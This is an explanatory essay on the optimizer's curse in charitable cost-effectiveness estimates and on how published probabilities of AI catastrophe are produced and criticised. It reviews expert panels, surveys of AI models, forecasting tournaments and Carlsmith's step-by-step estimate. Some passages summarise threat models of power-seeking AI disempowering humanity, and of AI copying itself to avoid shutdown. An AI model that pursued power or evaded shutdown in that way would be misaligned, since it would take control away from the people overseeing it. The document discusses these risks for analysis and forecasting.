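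The ranking can change when the estimates have different error sizes. The well-measured programme's estimate stays at 150, which is now higher than the adjusted 131. A speculative programme would need a raw estimate above 350 to rank first, and one of the ten will reach that only about 6% of the time. The donor's average result rises from 101 to 147.

Estimates for AI risk work and for malaria nets have very different errors. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, lists several independent kinds of evidence for nets. Randomized trials found that nets substantially reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and researchers have tested individual steps, such as whether the insecticide on a net still kills mosquitoes. AI work has no comparable trials, and its estimate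 is a product of guesses. A donor who ranks both kinds of estimate at face value will tend to favour the field with the largest errors, because the large overestimates go to the top of her list and she never looks at the large underestimates.

She may not know which estimates are unreliable. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit, because it tends to come from settings where early luck overwhelms skill. The same can happen with estimates. Keep the same prior, and suppose that half of all estimates have an error of 10 and half an error of 100, and that she cannot tell which are which. A programme estimated at 200 is then worth about 145 on average, and one estimated at 250 only about 138, because there is a 93% chance that the higher estimate came from the unreliable method.

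Initial estimates of unfamiliar risks may also be too high. According to one reader's summary, *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that people put the chance of existential catastrophe from almost any cause at around 10% by default, and lower it as they learn more. If so, estimates for poorly studied risks are already too high on average, and the optimizer's curse adds to that bias.

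### The wrong-way reduction

Muehlhauser used Karnofsky's doubts about AI risk as one of his opening examples and concluded that some skepticism was justified. The solution, which he called "rather straightforward," was to choose a prior, estimate the errors and apply Bayes's rule before ranking the options. Ben-Haim objects in his notes that the decision-maker may have no source for those probabilities.

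Chris Smith developed this into a general objection. He borrowed the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman, who uses it for a solution that looks simple but turns out to be more problematic than the original problem. Such solutions often depend on having something people usually lack. Here, the donor wants to know which programme is best, but to correct her estimates she must first know how much good programmes of every kind tend to do and how wrong her own estimates tend to be.

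Smith accepted that the method may work very well for an organisation with plenty of records of its predictions and results. Technology companies, for instance, test changes on randomly chosen users and launch the ones that do best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that the measured effects of the launched changes are often too high, and they use shrinkage to correct them. A company can check such a correction against what happens after launch. Most charitable programmes have no rigorous measurement of their impact, and Smith thought it was a mistake to fill the gap with invented numbers. Asked for the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he first thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He also rejected the idea that someone who knows nothing should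 treat all possibilities as equally likely.

Smith's post started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *[Link] The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. His most persistent critic there replied that any particular prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend. A correction might be too large or too small, but the donor would no longer err predictably in one direction. The critic also asked Smith for advice that applies to choosing the best-looking option and not to judging an option picked at random. Smith's suggestions, such as using several models and learning more about the subject, would improve any uncertain estimate, so his complaint seemed to be about putting numbers on poorly understood questions in general.

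Another commenter answered that Smith and Winkler's guarantee holds whatever prior a person uses, so it cannot show that her estimates match the world. He illustrated this with coins. In a simple version, a gambler has nine coins and wants the one most likely to land heads. She knows that one particular coin lands heads 70% of the time. The other eight are fair, but she doesn't know that, and considers every degree of bias equally likely. She flips each coin twice. If one of the eight lands heads both times, Bayes's rule gives it a 75% chance of heads on the next flip, so she prefers it to the coin she knows. At least one of the eight will land heads twice about 90% of the time. She therefore ends up with the best coin only about 10% of the time, slightly less often than if she had chosen at random.

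Smith's critic replied that this gambler lacked information, and that every method of reasoning suffers from that. He was right, but the example shows why a poor prior does more harm when there are many options. The donor with ten speculative programmes used a prior with a standard deviation of 50, which was too wide because the programmes were all worth exactly 100. Her corrected figure of 131 was still 31 too high, and with 30 programmes it would have been about 141. A prior can also be too narrow. If one speculative programme had been worth 300, its estimate would typically have shrunk to 140, and she would have rejected it in favour of the one worth 150.

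Donors can sometimes get a prior from the estimates themselves. Smith and Winkler's paper and a 2007 paper by Gelman and two colleagues both use this approach, which statisticians call hierarchical modelling. The donor's ten estimates would average about 100 and have a spread of about 100. If she knew that her errors were that large, she could infer that the programmes hardly differed and revise all ten estimates to about 100. But she could get the same estimates by perfectly measuring programmes whose true values had a spread of about 100. She still needs to know how large her errors are, and the programmes must be similar enough to share a prior.

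### Causes that nobody picked from a list

Many people who work on AI risk never ranked it against anything. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), by the blogger titotal, argues that the curse affects them anyway. He simulated a researcher who estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity and is typically off by a factor of around 100. The highest estimate was usually about 1%, and it was typically more than 50,000 times too high.

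A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the choice of parameters fully explained this result. When titotal reran the model with smaller errors and more variation between threats, the typical overestimate was still more than a hundredfold, though far below 50,000-fold. The original settings also nearly assume the conclusion, because they give any one threat only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%. Under those settings, even a correct estimate of 5% for AI would look like a mistake.

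Another commenter, Jack_S, replied that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone ranked or quantified such risks. Titotal had tried to answer this point in his post. He agreed that someone who picks a threat at random and estimates its probability is not subject to the curse. But he thought that people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier writers ranked AI as a serious threat, and that later estimates may repeat those writers' mistakes.

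The curse applies to the extent that errors in the estimates influenced the choice. A programmer who takes up AI safety because she knows about computers has not selected for an overestimate. If the arguments won her over, she may have selected for one even without calculating anything. A participant in the forum debate pointed out that the cause a person chooses is more likely than others to be one where she happened to hear weak arguments in favour and miss good ones against.

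Overestimation can also return at the next step, when a donor compares a speculative programme with a well-measured one. Suppose she chooses a single speculative programme to consider, without regard to its estimate, and its true value is 100. She will fund it only if its estimate is higher than the 150 that the well-measured programme is worth. Usually it won't be, but when it is, the estimate will average 214. The same problem affects anyone who funds AI work because its estimate is higher than that of malaria nets, even if AI work was the only alternative they considered.

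A new estimate of the chosen option would not have this bias if its errors were independent of those in the earlier estimates. Such independence is hard to get for AI risk, because estimators often read the same arguments and may make the same mistakes.

### What a correction would require

To correct a comparison between AI work and bed nets, an analyst would need to know how much good speculative programmes typically do, how much they vary, how large the errors in estimates of them are, and whether the estimator had already lowered the estimate. Jim Buhler, commenting on titotal's post, argued that donors have a reasonable prior that most health programmes are not extraordinarily effective, but no prior that covers both health and existential risk. He expected a programme to reduce existential risk to be either far better or far worse than the health programmes.

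The answer can depend almost entirely on these unknowns. Suppose an AI programme's raw estimate is 100 times the value of nets per dollar, with an error of two orders of magnitude, and the median speculative programme is worth a hundredth as much as nets. If speculative programmes vary by one order of magnitude around that median, the log-normal version of shrinkage gives the AI programme about half the expected value of nets. If they vary by one and a half orders, it gives the programme about twelve times the expected value of nets. No records could show which spread is right, because nobody has ever observed how much a programme changed the chance of an AI catastrophe.

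## How published AI risk probabilities are produced

Most published figures for p, the probability of an AI catastrophe, come from asking experts or forecasters for a number. In 2026 researchers also asked AI models. Some writers instead break the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities.

### A standing panel of forecasters

The newest forecasts by human experts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

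The ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median expert forecasts were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

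Panelists also gave answers that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
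| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the estimates under rapid progress are five times those under slow progress, and for 2030 they are about twelve times as high. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

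The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated how much of each person's estimate of total catastrophic risk came from AI. The median share among experts was about two thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Those with high shares thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while those with low shares considered the other main dangers substantial on their own.

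The 23% figure for rapid progress in LEAP's first report is the average expert's prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. It is not the probability of that scenario, so readers can't use it to weight the slow and rapid columns. The report's original wording made it look like a probability, and the institute corrected it after a commenter under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out the problem.

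### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts by leading AI models. It updates weekly, so a figure from it is hard to interpret without a date. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of four models' forecasts. At the launch in September 2026, these models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

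On September 10, 2026, the models' median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The event is nearly the same as LEAP's, and the models' figures for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times the human experts'. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5), which is below the experts' 2%, to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models' figures for a catastrophe from any cause, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100, were also about twice the experts'.

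The institute also had the models forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later, on an index that combines many tests. Under the assumption that progress would reach the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used many more models and a simpler method. On November 6, 2026, he asked 241 models from 33 developers, without web access, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question had no deadline, and he averaged five runs of each model. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

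More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% for a typical AI model at the low end of the price range to 13.2% for one at the high end. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate but raised the top of the plausible range it gave. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating a blend of what people have written.

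### Surveys of AI researchers

Kauk took his question from an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked the researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

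Each participant also received one of three more direct questions. The 1,321 who got the question that Kauk later reused gave a median of 5%. Another 661 were asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, although the first question covered this cause as well as others. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more.

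In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. That month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy that people can share even if they assign very different probabilities to AI risk.

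Two other recent surveys covered different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the University of Queensland's figures, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Its 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. Their threshold for a catastrophe could be as low as a million deaths. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%.

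### The 2022 tournament

In earlier work, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get experts and superforecasters to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers also had participants predict one another's forecasts and rewarded the most accurate predictions.

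Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

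AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight in their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. Participants in the top fifth at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates, with medians of 0.24% for AI experts, of whom there were only five, and 0.088% for superforecasters.

The skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. The other side listed many possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. They thought people would hand over critical systems because AI would run them much more efficiently.

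The superforecasters were optimistic partly because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, they had to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and their median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' figure for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds during the forecasting tournament, although they could earn money by persuading others. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risks from nuclear war and disease.

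### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For this project, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that leaves the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years.

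In a Forecasting Research Institute study, AI risk skeptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the institute did not think misunderstanding explained the gap.

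The two sides also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with median answers of 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned group. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

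Much of the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group came from different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while most of the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

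Participants looked for questions with an answer by 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The estimates were much closer when the groups considered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. On that basis, the skeptics put the probability of a severely bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

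### Estimates built from a chain of steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, took a different approach in 2021. He broke the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened. His first four were:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
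| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great harm, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |

The last two steps are that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that this outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, so he must have given these two steps a combined probability of around 37%. He later raised the overall estimate to about 10%.

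It is easy to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps hold. Trillion-dollar damage is more likely if the third step holds, meaning that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive. Someone who estimates the chance of such damage without assuming the third step will choose too low a figure, which makes the product of the probabilities too low.

Critics argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the final estimate too low. Many people are reluctant to give any step a probability above 90%, and small underestimates compound. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 80% each give 26%. A chain of steps also describes only one route to catastrophe, so it leaves out the others.

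The same effect can make the risk look larger if the steps lead to safety. The concerned participants in the 2023 project wrote that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If survival required six successes, each with a probability of 80%, its probability would be 26%. The analyst's choice of which outcome to break into steps can therefore make the result look reassuring or alarming.

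### When each step is uncertain

An entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk examined how disagreement about each step affects a Carlsmith-style chain. Its author asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each step toward a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming human-level AI is built. Multiplying their central estimates gave 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together.

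About half of the 5,000 simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The author averaged their log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and converted the average back into a probability, which gave 1.6%. On this view, we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and much of the danger comes from the small chance that we live in a very dangerous one.

A low probability at one step lowers the product more than a high probability at another can raise it, because no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose there are six steps, and each is independently equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%. In about two thirds of cases, at least three steps are at 30% and the product is 2% or less. In one case in 64, every step is at 90% and the product is 53%. The median product is 2%, but the mean is 4.7%, the same as if all six steps were at the average of 60%.

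When the steps vary independently, as they did in the contest entry's simulations, the mean equals the product of the steps' averages. The mean of the simulations therefore stayed close to the 15% that the contest's organisers started from, and the 1.6% describes how the risk is spread across possible worlds.

### Why an expected value uses the mean

Suppose a donor can't decide which side of the 2023 project to believe and gives each an even chance of being right. Her own probability of catastrophe is then

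0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% ≈ 10%

This follows from the ordinary rules of probability. If she expects to lose a fifth of everything at stake in one case and almost nothing in the other, and the two are equally likely, her expected loss is about a tenth. If she averaged the log odds instead, she would get 1.7% and undervalue prevention by a factor of about six. Even if she gave the concerned group only one chance in ten of being right, her probability would be 2.1%, almost eighteen times the skeptics' figure.

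A median does not depend on how high the answers above it are. On the question that Kauk reused, the AI researchers' median was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, because some gave very high figures. Using the median in an expected-value calculation would give less than a third of the result from using the mean. The two can also change differently over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

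The mean isn't always higher than the median. The published median of AIRO's four forecasts for 2050 is 6%, so the middle two must average 6%, but the mean of all four is 5.25%.

Organisations often publish medians because a few extreme answers can't move them much and they show what a typical respondent thinks. A plain mean is right for someone who considers every respondent equally likely to have the correct probability. Anyone who trusts some respondents more than others needs a weighted mean.

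Even the right mean for p is not always enough to estimate a programme's benefit, because the share of the risk that the programme removes, f, may depend on how large the risk is. Suppose a programme would remove 1% of the risk if the skeptics are right and none of it if the concerned group is right. Multiplying the donor's mean risk of 10% by the mean share of 0.5% gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Multiplying p by f in each case before averaging gives the correct chance, which is 0.5 × 0.12% × 1%, or about 1 in 170,000.

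### The main figures

The figures below are medians except where the table says otherwise.

| Event and deadline | Date of estimate | Respondents | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | November 2026 | 241 AI models | 10% |
| AI-caused death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | September 10, 2026 | Four AI models (AIRO) | 12.3% |
| AI-caused death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | 5% |
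| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | February 2026 | 59 people prominent in existential-risk work | 25% (mean 34%) |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | April–May 2023 | 11 concerned participants | 20% |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | April–May 2023 | 11 skeptics | 0.12% |
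| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | October 2022 | 29 AI experts | 3% |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from out-of-control AI, if human-level AI gets built | 2022 | 42 people interested in AI risk | 1.6% (average of log odds) |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 2021 | Carlsmith | 5%, later about 10% (his own estimates) |

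## Whether these probabilities deserve any weight

Published estimates of AI risk differ so much that some critics think governments should ignore all of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a probability needs justification. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A forecaster could answer with records of similar past events, a theory from which the probability follows, or a history of good judgement. They argue that nobody has any of these for extinction by AI.

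### Past cases and theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, the reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in geopolitics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, wrote that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI risk, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases give no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

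Even a long record may not help in estimating the probability of extreme outcomes. The blogger titotal uses terrorism as an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the recorded death tolls span three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven. If the trend curved slightly downward, the true figure could be a thousand times lower.

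Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's agriculture. Some AI forecasters have tried to build a theory by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much weaker than the physics of asteroids, and it does not address whether people would keep control of such an AI.

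### Relying on judgement

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations hoping for quantitative models, but found speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

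The wording of a question can change the answer even more. Titotal describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The median was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one median must be badly wrong. These were members of the public, and wording may affect specialists less, but the AI researchers' median in 2023 also depended on the question.

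### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions may not be a reason to trust their estimates of AI risk, because the skill might not carry over. They give the example of a good election forecaster, who would not convince anyone that aliens are coming. They also argue that exaggerating small probabilities barely affects a forecaster's score on ordinary measures.

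Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score on a question is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Suppose that one forecaster, F, always knows the true probability. Another, G, gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions G scores about 0.0025 points worse on average, which comes to 0.000025 points over all questions. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3 points. Averaging over N questions divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so for luck to be no larger than F's advantage, N must be about

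(0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 140 million

Narayanan and Kapoor put the answer at around a hundred million, or around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors. They conclude that anyone who systematically overestimates rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

This claim is too strong, because their example assumes that F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A gross exaggeration would show up with even fewer. Someone who assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events should expect at least one to happen, since the chance of none happening is 5%.

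Researchers could find out which forecasters overestimate the probability of rare events such as floods and bank failures. They would still not know whether forecasters who are accurate about those events are also accurate about AI, so the lack of cases similar to AI is a more serious obstacle than the scoring rule.

### Reasons to expect estimates that are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are mostly too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among people who agree. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. Forecasters overlap with the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, and people who are worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Later forecasters could also treat published medians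 as a standard answer and adjust them only slightly. Titotal describes the same process, in which one prominent thinker's guess of 5% becomes the moderate position in a community.

They also blame the logarithmic scoring rule. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. But an expected-value calculation also needs the average, so this incentive does not distort it.

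Other biases lead people to underestimate the risk. Titotal mentions that people tend to assume the future will resemble the present and want to avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, but they leave them out mainly because advocates cite high estimates to justify limits on people's freedom, and they think those advocates should bear the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for a government, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. A donor who wants the best estimate has to consider errors in both directions.

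### Justifying policy to the public

Their objection is partly about political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For instance, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes those companies an explanation, and a forecaster's guess of 10% is a weak one. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

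They do not object to forecasts as an academic exercise and accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. A foundation spending its own money does not coerce anyone, so it can act on a probability that it could not justify to every reasonable citizen, though it still has to consider whether the probability is right.

Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust such probabilities, remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Their remark suggests a threshold of around 0.015%, so even people who distrust these probabilities seem to need rough ones.

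### Defending numbers for unprecedented events

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves forecasting when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Leaving out the number only makes the forecast harder to check, because people understand words like "unlikely" very differently.

The reply compares someone who puts AI risk at one in a million with someone who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and now raises her estimate of AI risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and moves only to 10.2%. The first person's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of learning that the risk is one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000,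 ten times her original figure. Nobody could have caught this mistake if she had said only "very unlikely".

Forecasts can also track a developing danger. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast reached 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of events like these, which have many precedents and may be settled within months.

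Doubts about reliability also count against confident low estimates. One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor how they could be sure that restrictions on AI were unnecessary if nobody can forecast the risk. To keep an overall probability below 0.1%, a person must give less than a 1% chance to the view that the risk is 10% or more. Showing that this view is based on guesswork does not justify more than 99% confidence that it is wrong.

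But ignorance isn't a reason for a high estimate either. Titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. Scientists put it at about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Ed would have done better to ask how often such eruptions happen, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

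Another reader noted that people who give p(doom) figures rarely specify how much prevention they assume. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact as if nobody would try to stop it. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of building a product that sells. A forecast may be low because the forecaster expects governments to act. If officials treat that forecast as a reason to do nothing, it will be too low. A donor considering one extra programme has an easier task, since she needs to estimate only the risk that remains after everyone else does what she expects.

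### The dispute over Hubinger's 10%

In September 2026 these arguments reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and wrote of the chance of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

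Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post received over 110 million views. It explained that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's title sounds like an expert's estimate based on evidence. Gold accepted that AI poses serious risks but wanted researchers to describe them without inventing a number. He added that Hubinger had graduated from college only in 2019. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, decades more experience would not have made Hubinger's estimate much better.

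Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that pooling many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She also misstated Hubinger's deadline as 2030, when he had said a decade. She may have confused this with Coxon's reference to the end of the decade.

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what such forecasts are for. Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for human extinction. Harford also doubted that an accurate number would help much. He described planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never considered that people might want it in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p would still not know which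 AI rules to adopt. A figure for p matters more to a donor choosing between AI work and malaria nets, who needs one to compare them.

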